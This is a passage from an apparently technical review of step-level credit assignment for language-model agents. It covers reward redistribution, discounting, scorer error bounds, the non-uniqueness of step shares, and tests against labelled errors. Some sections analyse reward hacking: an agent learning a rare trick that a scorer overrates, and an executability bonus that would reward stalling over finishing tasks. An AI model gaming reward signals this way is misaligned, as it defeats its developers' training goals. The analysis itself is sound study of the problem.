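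Discounting the step rewards can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose a shopping agent can finish in three steps with a score of 0.9, all credited to step 1, or with a score of 1, all credited to step 3. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the totals are 0.9 and 0.81, so the agent prefers the worse result. If both scores arrived at the end, they would be worth 0.73 and 0.81, and the agent would prefer the better result.

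RUDDER's learning methods and the gradient argument in SPA's appendix both assume no discount, but SPA's training objective contains a discount factor. Wang and colleagues do not give its value, and the instructions for their code, *SPA-RL-Agent* (WangHanLinHenry, 2025), list neither a discount nor a reward scale. The code builds partly on an earlier project, *Codes for StepTool*, whose example configuration sets the discount to 0.99. SPA may have used the same value, but the example does not establish that it did.

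A discount of 0.99 per step has a modest effect, since a reward at step 20 still counts for 83 percent as much as one at step 1. The effect is much larger if the discount applies to every token. PPO code for language models often assigns rewards token by token, as NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes. At 0.99 per token, a reward 50 tokens later counts for only 61 percent as much.

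Discounting remains in use for agents. In *SLEA-RL* (2026), the return from step $t$ is the terminal score multiplied by $\gamma^{T-t}$. A developer who wants to redistribute such a score can multiply each contribution by the same factor. The discounted total is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\gamma^{T-t}\,\hat c_t = \gamma^{T-1} R(\tau),$$

which is what the discounted terminal score would have been worth. This requires the length of the run, which is known once the run has finished. The shaping formula of Ng and colleagues solves the same problem by including $\gamma$ in the change of potential.

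### Errors in the predicted total

A trained scorer rarely matches the terminal score exactly. Suppose that its total differs from the score by at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible run, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected predicted total. For every policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ then differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy according to the predicted totals and $\pi^*$ is the best according to the scores,

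$$J(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ J(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest expected predicted total. Therefore, if training on the contributions finds the best policy for them, that policy's expected final score is at most twice the largest error below the best achievable.

The factor of two is necessary. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, a run with a score of 1 and a run with a score of 0.5 can both have a predicted total of 0.75. An agent that maximizes the predicted total could then choose either run, and choosing the worse one lowers the score by 0.5, which is $2\varepsilon$.

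The bound requires a small error on every run, including runs that only a later version of the agent produces. A low average error on old data does not guarantee this. Suppose one old run in a thousand uses a trick that scores 0 but has a predicted total of 1, and the scorer is exact on all the others. The mean squared error is only 0.001. If the best strategy without the trick averages 0.8, training on the predicted total can lead the agent to use the trick every time, even though it is rare in the scorer's training data, and the agent's average score then falls to 0.

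Limiting how far the policy moves gives a weaker guarantee. If no run becomes more than $w$ times as likely as it was in the old data, the average absolute error grows by a factor of at most $w$. But $w$ can grow quickly with the length of the run. Even if each action becomes at most 1.2 times as likely, the upper limit of PPO's usual clipping range, a run of 20 actions could become 38 times as likely in a single round.

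### Scores that vary for the same run

The same trajectory can receive different scores, for instance because the grader is a language model that samples its verdict. No fixed set of contributions can then match every score. A scorer trained with squared error learns the average score for each trajectory instead.

Matching the expected score is enough to preserve each policy's expected return, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues explicitly allow a method to redistribute that score. Doing so can also reduce noise. If a grader accepts a certain run 80 percent of the time, its verdict is 1 or 0 with a variance of 0.16, whereas the steps' contributions always add up to 0.8.

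SPA's totals can at best average over the possible replies to the last action. These totals also preserve the expected return, because the probabilities of those replies do not depend on the policy once the history and the last action are given.

The guarantee fails if the scorer lacks information that the policy can influence. If its input does not show which mug the agent took, the average score after washing depends on how often the old agent took the right one. That average becomes wrong as the agent changes.

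### RUDDER's correction term

RUDDER restores the equivalence even when its predictor is wrong. After the last step, it pays the difference between the terminal score and the total of the contributions as one extra reward:

$$\hat c_{\text{corr}} = R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t .$$

The complete total then equals the terminal score on every run, including new kinds of run where the predictor fails. For the trick that scores 0 but has a predicted total of 1, the correction is −1. Training no longer favours the trick, as long as the correction is credited to the actions that make up the trick.

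Because the correction comes at the end, part of the original credit assignment problem returns. The scorer from the second section that uses only the current action gives the mug task's four runs totals of 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, so the corrections are $+0.25$, $-0.25$, $-0.25$ and $+0.25$. When the agent washes the wrong mug, it still receives an undeserved reward for washing, and the correction cancels the excess one step later. An algorithm that credits each action only with its own contribution would not apply the correction to the washing step and would keep rewarding the mistake.

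If the predictor always outputs 0, the correction is the whole terminal score and redistribution has no effect. If the predictor is perfect, the correction averages zero and contains only the randomness in the score itself. SPA's reward formula has no correction term, so the agent's total reward includes any error the scorer makes.

### Adding other rewards

Developers often add other reward terms to the contributions. For example, PPO for language models commonly subtracts a penalty at every token for moving away from a reference model, as NVIDIA describes. This changes which policy is best, because the agent must then balance the score against the penalty. But the penalty does not depend on how the score is divided among the steps, so two return-equivalent schemes remain equivalent if both include it.

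SPA adds a reward that its comparison with the terminal score does not include. To discourage invalid commands, Wang and colleagues set the reward for each step to

$$r_t = \hat c_t + 0.5\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment can execute the action and 0 otherwise. If the contributions match the score, the undiscounted total is the score plus half the number of executable actions. Two extra valid actions are therefore worth as much as completing the task.

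The consequences follow from the run lengths that Wang and colleagues list for their three benchmarks. The table assumes that every action is valid and that success scores 1 and failure 0:

| Benchmark | Average steps | Maximum steps | Total for a success of average length | Total for a failure of maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3.6 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| ALFWorld | 8.0 | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
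| VirtualHome | 11.5 | 20 | 6.75 | 10.0 |

In all three, a long failure earns more than a typical success. In ALFWorld, an agent earns the highest total, 11, by performing harmless valid actions until it completes the task on the last permitted step. A discount factor of 0.99 per step would barely change the comparison, since the long failure would still earn about 9.1 and the eight-step success less than 4.9. The success would earn more only if the factor were below about 0.87.

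These figures are calculated from the published formula, so they do not show that SPA's agents learned to stall. In the ALFWorld experiment, the version with the executability reward completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks than the version without it. Reinforcement learning lasted only one epoch, which may have given the agents little time to learn to stall. Scaling in the code could also change the balance between the two rewards.

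A fixed reward per valid step would be harmless if every run had the same number of valid steps, because it would add the same amount to every total. When lengths vary, a developer could instead reward the share of actions that are valid. With the same weight of 0.5, a fully valid failure in ALFWorld would earn 0.5 and a fully valid success 1.5, whatever their lengths. This would still favour valid actions, but an agent whose actions are all valid could no longer increase its reward by prolonging the run.

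## Why the total does not settle the shares

The sum condition fixes one number per run, but a run has as many contributions as steps. To see how much this leaves open, take any function $\Phi$ that attaches a number to every prefix, with two restrictions: it is 0 for the instruction alone, and it equals the terminal score for a finished run. Let each step's contribution be the change in this function:

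$$\hat c_t = \Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t = \Phi(h_T) - \Phi(h_0) = R(\tau).$$

The sum condition then holds in every run, whatever values $\Phi$ takes in between. The converse is also true. If contributions depend only on the prefix and satisfy the sum condition, their running total is a function of this kind. Choosing valid contributions therefore amounts to choosing the intermediate values of $\Phi$, and the scores do not restrict those values. (The previous section added a potential to the terminal score, so that potential had to return to 0. Here $\Phi$ replaces the score and ends at the score itself.)

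In the mug task, a scorer that sees the whole history assigns eight numbers: two for the cupboard and the drawer, two for the idle steps that follow them, and four for washing or skipping with each mug. The four runs give four equations. Each equation contains a last-step contribution that appears in no other, so the equations are independent and always have a solution. Four numbers remain free: the values of $\Phi$ after the cupboard, after the drawer, and after each idle step.

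Longer runs leave more numbers free. With two possibilities at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 complete runs and 1,048,574 free numbers. SPA's 28,510 scores for roughly 228,000 ALFWorld steps would leave about 200,000 numbers free if no two runs had a step in common. A neural network cannot set all of these numbers independently, because it gives similar outputs for similar prefixes. But which solution it learns, among those it can represent, still depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the order of the data.

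A step's contribution may also depend on what happens later in the run, as attention shares and Shapley values do. The mug task then has twelve unknowns, three for each run, and the totals leave eight of them free. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow for this in their definition and note that redistributions "can be very general".

### Dividing one success in five ways

The table shows five ways to divide the score of the successful run. Every row adds up to 1, including the separate starting entry that some methods have. The last three columns compare the two actions at each choice by subtracting one action's average contribution from the other's. These differences determine what the agent learns if the algorithm weights each action only by its own contribution.

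| Split | Start | Cupboard, idle, wash | Cupboard minus drawer | Wash minus skip, right mug | Wash minus skip, wrong mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last step | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Value differences | 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.375, 0, 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reversed | 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
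| True difference in action value | | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the last step gets the whole score, the agent learns to wash the right mug but not which door to open. Giving each step a third of the score is the uniform weighting from the first section divided by the number of steps, and it has the same faults. Value differences match the true differences at all three choices. Shapley values get the choice of door right on average, but they underrate washing the right mug and reward washing the wrong one.

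The reversed split sets $\Phi$ to −1 after the cupboard and +1 after the drawer. Opening the drawer then earns a point, which the agent loses at the last step whatever it does. An agent that learns from each step's own contribution would learn to open the drawer and fail every time. A developer who only compared the sums with the scores would find no error.

Every split based on prefixes rates the last choice correctly. Any two options for the last step start from the same prefix, and $\Phi$ equals the score after that step, so their contributions differ by the same amount as their scores. Mistakes can only occur at earlier steps, which are the steps redistribution is supposed to help with.

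### What unlimited data would leave open

Ren and colleagues called the fitting problem ill-posed because there were too few scores. More runs would ease that shortage but would not remove the ambiguity, because the count for the mug task is already based on the scorer having the exact score of every possible run.

Skalse and colleagues proved that even exact returns for all trajectories determine the rewards only up to a potential function. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, full observation of the state, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and runs without a time limit. The reward for a step may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

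To prove it, they take two reward functions that give every possible trajectory from the start the same return. Follow some path to a state $s$ in $n$ steps, then continue in any way. The return of the whole trajectory is the return of the path plus $\gamma^n$ times the return of the continuation. The two reward functions agree on the whole, so any gap between them on the continuation must cancel the gap on the path. The gap on the path stays the same when the continuation changes, so the gap on the continuation can depend only on $s$. Call it $P(s)$. Comparing a state with the next one gives

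$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma P(s') - P(s).$$

Agent runs usually end after a limited number of steps and have no discount. The same argument works for them with $\gamma = 1$, because the return of a finite run still splits into a path and a continuation. The ambiguity is even larger for language-model agents. In an ordinary decision problem, $P$ must have the same value at a state however the agent got there, but a language-model agent can reach a given prefix in only one way, so $\Phi$ can take a separate value for every history.

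How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues show that if the learner sees only noisy comparisons between runs, where the probability of picking the better run depends on the difference in return, it also can't determine a constant added at the start of every run. This applies to scorers trained on pairs of better and worse runs. Numerical returns for fragments of runs would determine the reward for every reachable step, since a single step is also a fragment.

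In the mug task, however, returns for fragments would not help. The environment gives no reward before the end, so the recovered reward function would assign the whole score to the last step. By contrast, in the simulated robot tasks that Ren and colleagues used, the environment computes a real reward at every step and the experimenters hide it, so a scorer's estimates of those rewards can be right or wrong. Most agent tasks have no hidden step rewards, so developers first have to decide what should count as a step's contribution.

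The ambiguity does not matter for finding the best policy, because all prefix-based splits imply the same advantages. But any of the four free numbers could mislead someone who reads the raw contributions to find the step that went wrong. And if the environment changes and makes new transitions possible, the scores from old runs do not constrain the contributions of those transitions.

### Attributions that add up but mislead

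Research on explaining neural networks has produced a stronger negative result. A feature attribution method explains a model's output for one input by giving each input feature a number. For example, it might divide an applicant's predicted probability of repaying a loan among income, age and existing debt. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

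- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

Two widely used methods have both properties: SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from the attribution how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower the prediction. They measure a user's rule by its sensitivity and specificity, which are the worst-case probabilities of recognizing each of the two behaviours. For every complete and linear method and every rule that uses only the attribution, they prove that

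$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves equality.

The proof uses the model's average output over the baseline. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's attribution to equal the output minus this average. Changing the model far from the input can give the average any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change in income, yet income can have the same attribution in both.

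The theorem has three main conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, although Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must contain certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. The result concerns the worst case over all such models, but the problem also appears on average. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

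The theorem does not transfer directly to an agent's steps. An action is a piece of text with no continuous scale, and earlier actions influence later ones. The mechanism does transfer, at least to Shapley values. Suppose the mug task's grader gives 0.2 to a run that takes the wrong mug and leaves it alone, but still gives 0 if the agent washes it. Washing the wrong mug now lowers the score from 0.2 to 0. Its Shapley value is three eighths of this loss plus one eighth of what washing achieves with the right mug:

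$$\tfrac38 \cdot (-0.2) + \tfrac18 \cdot 1 = +0.05.$$

The harmful action gets a positive contribution because washing would have helped in a different run. Its value difference is −0.1, since the agent could expect 0.1 before the choice and gets 0 after it. Value differences avoid this error because they compare the available actions given what has already happened in the run.

Even so, an advantage only compares an action with the policy's average. If the agent has ten options and chooses one with a positive advantage, several of the others could still have been better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it.

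### Separating skill from luck

Now suppose the mug task has randomness outside the agent, and washing works only 80 percent of the time. The value after opening the cupboard falls to $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$, and the value at the start falls to 0.2. In a successful run, opening the cupboard raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.4, and the decision to wash raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from the environment, when the washing works.

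| Run | Start | Choice of door | Choice at step 3 | Luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, washing works | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |
| cupboard, washing fails | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| cupboard, skip | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| drawer, wash or skip | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this decomposition for any decision problem. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, whose actions are the replies and whose policy is the environment's transition probabilities. Nature then has an advantage function too, which measures how much better a reply is than the average reply. Without a discount, and with prefixes in place of states, the result is

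$$R(\tau) = V(h_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \underbrace{A(h_{t-1}, a_t)}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{V(h_t) - Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)}_{\text{luck}} \Big).$$

To illustrate the difference, they describe two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Only one wins, but their choices of numbers were equally good.

Value differences include luck in the step's contribution, so washing gets +0.6 when it works and −0.4 when it fails, which still averages to the correct +0.4. RUDDER's version would put the luck in the correction term, because washing is the last step. Both versions satisfy the sum condition, but the same action gets the same contribution in the first two rows of the table only when luck has a separate entry.

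The decomposition can also predict what a new policy would achieve. If the agent now always opens the cupboard and washes, the luck terms average to zero and the old policy's skill terms add up to the improvement. The expected score is $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8$, which is the success rate of washing. Most other splits with the correct total can't be used to predict the new score this way.

### Conditions that single out one answer

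A method needs some constraint beyond the total to produce a unique set of contributions. The table gives the results for the original mug task, in which washing always works.

| Added condition | Start | Cupboard | Idle | Wash | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero average over the policy's actions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | Requires action and reply probabilities |
| Training on every prefix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | Requires many outcomes after similar prefixes |
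| Lowest variance between steps | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | Gives credit to routine steps |
| Dependence on the current state only | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $1-x$ | Restricts the score and still leaves $x$ open |
| Shapley axioms | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | Ignores the order of steps and needs $2^T$ subsets |

**Zero average over the policy's actions.** This condition requires the contributions of the available actions to average zero at every decision point, weighted by the policy's probabilities. With a starting entry included, the mug task has nine unknowns. The scores give four equations and the decision points give five, with one at the start, two before the idle step and two before the final choice. The contributions cancel when averaged over all runs, so the starting entry must be the average score, 0.25. Over the runs that open the cupboard, the contributions after step 1 cancel, so the starting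 entry plus the cupboard's contribution must be the average score of those runs, 0.5. The remaining contributions follow in the same way.

Pan and Schölkopf's uniqueness theorem generalizes this argument. If the environment is random, a second condition requires the luck terms to average zero over the environment's possible replies to each action. Pan and Schölkopf fit a starting value, skill terms and luck terms to the observed returns by least squares, subject to both conditions. The true values, advantages and luck terms are the only solution if the policy that generated the runs has a nonzero probability of reaching every possible transition. That policy can differ from the one whose advantages they estimate. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, but the averaging argument also works for finite runs without a discount.

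The conditions are hard to enforce for a language-model agent. Pan and Schölkopf subtract the policy's average from the network's output, which is simple when a game offers only a few moves. An agent that writes its actions as text has too many possible actions to average over directly, so a developer would have to estimate the average from samples. The luck condition is even harder to enforce, because it requires the probabilities of replies such as web pages or error messages. Pan and Schölkopf train an additional network to compress replies into a small set of codes, and they list the extra computation and tuning as a limitation.

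They tested the method on five simplified Atari games with 20 random seeds. The luck terms made no difference in the games without randomness. In the random games, agents did best with both kinds of term, worse without the luck terms, and worst with neither kind.

Each step's share also depends on the agent's policy, because advantages change when the policy changes. The same score for the same run can therefore be divided differently later.

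The outcome predictor from the third section needs no explicit constraint, because training it to predict the terminal score at every prefix determines all the intermediate values of $\Phi$. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the differences in $\Phi$ are the same as under the zero-average condition, apart from luck.

The value is hardest to estimate in the middle of a run. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the two ends as anchor points, where the value at the start is the average score over the attempts and the value at the end is the run's own score. In between, a model has to infer both how the grader works and how the agent is likely to continue. The paper's value model also receives up to 32 other attempts as context. More attempts make it more accurate, with diminishing returns. The reported scaling exponent of about −0.16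 would mean that doubling the number of attempts reduces the error by roughly a tenth.

A correct total does not show that these intermediate values are correct. *OPPO* (2026) expresses them as odds of success. Each token multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability in successful runs to its probability in failed runs. In the mug task, the agent opens the cupboard in every successful run and in a third of failed runs, so the ratio is 3 and the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1. The total credit always equals the outcome minus the starting probability, even if the estimated ratios for the steps in between are wrong. The true ratios depend on how the agent would act given that it will succeed or fail, which no one can observe directly.

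**Low variance between steps.** A method can also choose the most even split, as RRD's penalty encourages. Among all exact, prefix-based splits of the mug task, the one with the lowest average variance within a run gives 0.17 each to the cupboard and the idle step and 0.67 to washing. Skipping the wash gets −0.33, and everything after the drawer gets 0. This split is unique and easy to compute, but it gives an action that changes nothing the same credit as finding the right mug. The small constant in Efroni and colleagues' regression has a similar effect. If every history has its own entry and the constant shrinks towards 0, the regression's shares approach 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If contributions may depend on the whole run, the equal split has the lowest variance, which is zero.

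Requiring each step's contribution to depend on the current state, and not on the history before it, helps when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose the agent may look around the kitchen any number of times, and the state records only which mug the agent holds and whether that mug is clean. A run with one look then has the same score as an otherwise identical run with two, so looking around must contribute 0. The scores still do not determine how to divide the credit between opening the cupboard and washing the mug, because no other route leads to the right mug.

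In general, the remaining freedom depends on how the states are connected. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting rewards to the current state and action rules out some potential functions in most environments. In a deterministic environment it rules out none, since the state and action determine the next state. This restriction also limits which scores the contributions can match, as the second section showed. Ren and colleagues note that if the score is not a sum of such contributions, a learner might have to try every possible trajectory to recover it.

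Shapley values and value differences are both calculated from the same expected scores, so more data could not show that 0.375 is the right share for the cupboard and 0.25 is wrong. The choice depends on the purpose, and value differences are the better guide for deciding on the next action. Shapley-type rankings can also change when a model is retrained, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) attributes to correlated features.

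### Two views of the log-ratio

The log-ratio method trains only on totals, yet Yuan and colleagues prove an exact formula for every partial sum. This seems to contradict the argument that a total leaves the shares open. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, call the contributions of individual tokens "weakly identified". Both papers' claims are correct, but they assume different amounts of information.

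The scorer in this method is a language model, so at every prefix the probabilities of its possible next actions must add up to 1. In terms of contributions, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat c_t/\beta} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}\big] = 1.$$

Like the zero-average condition, this adds one equation per decision point, giving the mug task nine equations for nine unknowns, including the starting constant. For large $\beta$, the exponential is approximately $1 + \hat c_t/\beta$, and the equation becomes the zero-average condition under the reference policy. The contributions therefore approach the true advantages when the reference is the agent's own policy.

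The derivation in *From r to Q* leads to the same conclusion. When actions fully determine what comes next, the log-ratio equals the original reward plus the change in a potential function. It is therefore one of the splits that a total allows, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines which one. Earlier work on text generation has a similar requirement. In *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), the targets for single tokens are equivalent to a target for whole sequences only if the two agree on every possible sequence.

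Real training data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Suppose the scorer for the mug task, with $\beta = 1$, is trained on only two of the four runs: the successful one, and the one that opens the drawer and skips the wash. Even if it matches their correct totals from the earlier calculation, 0.643 and −0.357, opening the cupboard can contribute anything from −0.05 to +0.50, with washing making up the rest.

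For example, the scorer could give the cupboard 0 and washing the full 0.643. Both observed totals would still be exact, but the two unseen runs would get the wrong ratings. The run that washes the wrong mug would get +0.26 and the run that leaves the right mug dirty would get −2.32, although the correct total for both is −0.357. Yuan and colleagues' formula remains valid for this scorer because it averages over the scorer's ratings of all four runs, including the two wrong ratings.

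In the mathematics experiments, Yuan and colleagues had eight solutions per problem, a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Most of the ratings that determine a partial sum are therefore for texts that the scorer was not trained on. The usual losses also do not specify exact totals. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting token scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

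To fix this, Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it on every prefix. They divide the partial sum by the number of tokens so far and train this average to be above a positive threshold in successful runs and below the corresponding negative threshold in failed ones. A step's signal is the change in the undivided partial sum. The thresholds help separate good prefixes from bad ones, but the scores are then no longer calibrated probabilities, and the changes do not add up to the terminal score. The training target also depends on how the current agent would continue from each prefix, so they keep updating the scorer with new runs while the agent learns.

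## Checking step contributions against experiments and labelled errors

Different sets of step contributions can add up to the same final score, so even a perfect fit to that score cannot show that the contributions are right. Checking them requires outside information, such as what happens when the agent continues from the middle of a run, which step an expert blames for a failure, or how the result changes when another action replaces the original one. Training comparisons, such as the one between SPA and random or equal rewards, show whether contributions are useful, but inaccurate contributions can be useful too.

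### Errors on fresh runs

The easiest test compares the summed contributions with the terminal score on runs that the scorer has not seen. These runs should come from new instructions, because a large model can memorize how often the agent succeeds at each old one. The largest errors matter as well as the average, since training can steer the agent towards a rare kind of run whose total is far too high. Failing this test is a good reason to reject a scorer, but passing it is little evidence that the individual contributions are right. For example, the reversed split of the mug task has zero error even though it penalizes opening the right cupboard.

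Some scorers have no fixed scale, so developers test how well they rank runs. Oh and colleagues call the log-ratio between a trained agent and its starting model the "progress advantage", and they used it to predict which runs of customer-service agents had succeeded. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across four models, the progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same runs directly, reached 0.52 to 0.73 on the airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.90 on the retail tasks. The rule that worked best took the highest token score in each step and averaged over the steps, so a good AUROC under that rule is not evidence that the contributions add up to the score.

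With an outcome predictor, developers can run a more demanding version of the test by comparing its prediction at every prefix with the final score. The expected squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the value. After step 1 of the mug task, the exact predictions (0.5 for the cupboard and 0 for the drawer) have a mean squared error of 0.125. A predictor that stays at 0.25 until the last step has an error of 0.1875, although its last prediction is just as accurate. This comparison can identify the better of two predictors but can't measure how far its predictions are from the true values, because the lowest achievable error depends on the agent's later choices and is usually unknown.

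### Continuing from the middle of a run

A developer can estimate the value of a prefix directly by restoring the environment to the point where the prefix ends, letting the agent finish the task many times and averaging the final scores. The average should match the prediction for that prefix, and the change in the average from one prefix to the next should match the contribution of the step between them.

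*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) used continuations to estimate the chance of success after every step in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated science experiments. In one example, an agent had to place a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly went to the toilet and searched the shelves, but then it looked for the roll in a drawer that did not exist, and it failed the task. Comparing continuations from before and after that mistake can show whether it ended the agent's chances or left time to recover.

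A cheaper alternative reuses runs that happen to pass through the same state. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, merge an agent's attempts at a task into one graph. Each node is a state, and each edge is an action that the agent took in some run. Their method, GraphGPO, computes the distance from each state to the goal:

$$d(s) = \min_{(s,a,s')} \big[c(s,a) + d(s')\big], \qquad d(s_{\text{goal}}) = 0,$$

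where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action. In their experiments every action costs 1, so the distance is the smallest number of recorded steps that leads to success. If no recorded path leads from a state to the goal, its distance is infinite.

Cheng and colleagues counted how many steps made progress early in training on ALFWorld, with eight runs per task and at most 50 steps per run. About 22.0 percent of the steps in failed runs made progress, and about 65.3 percent of the steps in successful runs did not. Uniform weighting penalizes the first group and rewards the second. The paper does not separately define progress for this count, and its closest definition is a reduction in the distance to the goal.

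By that definition, opening the cupboard in a failed run of the mug task counts as progress if the agent succeeded from there in another attempt. Looking around changes nothing, so the graph merges the states before and after it, and the step counts as no progress. But the result depends on which attempts the graph contains. With a success rate of one in four, all eight attempts fail about 10 percent of the time, and then the graph contains no path to the goal. The distance also doesn't account for probabilities, so a state one action from success counts as close even if the agent rarely takes that action.

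### Training on prefixes compared with training on totals

Gao and colleagues compared their scorer trained on every prefix, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), with Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio scorer, whose loss uses only the total. With $\hat c_i$ as the log-ratio contribution of token $i$, IPVRM's running average and loss are

$$\bar v_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \hat c_i,$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell \log \sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

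Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\ell$ is the label of the finished solution (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and $m = 5$ is the margin, which sets the positive and negative thresholds for the averages.

The training data contained one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, both sampled from the same language model. Half of the solutions were therefore correct, however hard the problems were. This is another reason, besides the margin, why IPVRM's averages do not estimate the chance of success. A prefix that contains a mistake is still labelled "correct" if the solution goes on to reach the right answer.

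Gao and colleagues tested the contributions on ProcessBench, a collection of written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first wrong step. The F1 score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognizing that correct solutions have none. They also tested the totals by using each scorer to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to new problems. The ranking columns give the average percentage of correct choices.

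| Base model | Step-error F1, trained on totals | Step-error F1, IPVRM | Ranking, trained on totals | Ranking, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

On three of the four models, the scorers rank whole solutions almost equally well, but IPVRM is 3 to 8 points better at finding errors. Testing only the ranking would have missed this difference. Changing the weights in IPVRM's loss can improve one result while worsening the other. On Qwen3-0.6B, putting more weight on late prefixes raised ranking accuracy on one problem set from 45.2 to 46.5 percent but lowered the F1 for finding errors from 39.1 to 37.2. Putting more weight on early prefixes lowered ranking accuracy to 43.1 percent and raised the F1 to 40.1.

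The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on prefixes. IPVRM also divides by length, uses a margin and sets the scale $\beta$ to 10 instead of 0.05. Without the margin, its F1 on Qwen3-0.6B was 37.0, so the margin accounts for about 2 of the 13.7 points. The published ablations do not separate the effects of the other changes. Part of IPVRM's lead may also come from handling unfamiliar formatting better, because the training solutions marked their steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, while ProcessBench uses another format.

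The size of the lead also depends on how the test scores a step. The table uses the sum of the contributions within each step. With the running total up to the end of the step instead, as in Yuan and colleagues' original procedure, IPVRM scores 32.1 on Qwen3-0.6B and the scorer trained on totals scores 23.8. Q-RM, a token-level reward model trained on pairs of answers rather than on prefixes, came within one point of IPVRM's F1 on every model except Llama-3.2-1B. All of these results are for mathematics texts, where no environment adds replies or luck.

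Gao and colleagues also checked IPVRM against continuations. They cut solutions at random points, tried each of the five most probable next tokens, and let the model finish once from each of the 2,500 branches. The prefix value predicted, with an AUROC of 0.64, whether the answer would be correct. A single token's contribution had a correlation of only 0.02 with correctness, about one standard error from zero.

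That correlation does not show that the contributions are wrong. Suppose that one solution in three is correct and that the choice of a token typically changes the chance of success by one percentage point. Even the exact advantages would then correlate with single results at only about 0.02, because most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the problem and from later tokens. A useful token-level test would need many continuations per branch.

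### Labelled mistakes in agent runs

Several agent benchmarks label the step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The best method at the time found this step in only 8.77 percent of the runs by hand-crafted systems.

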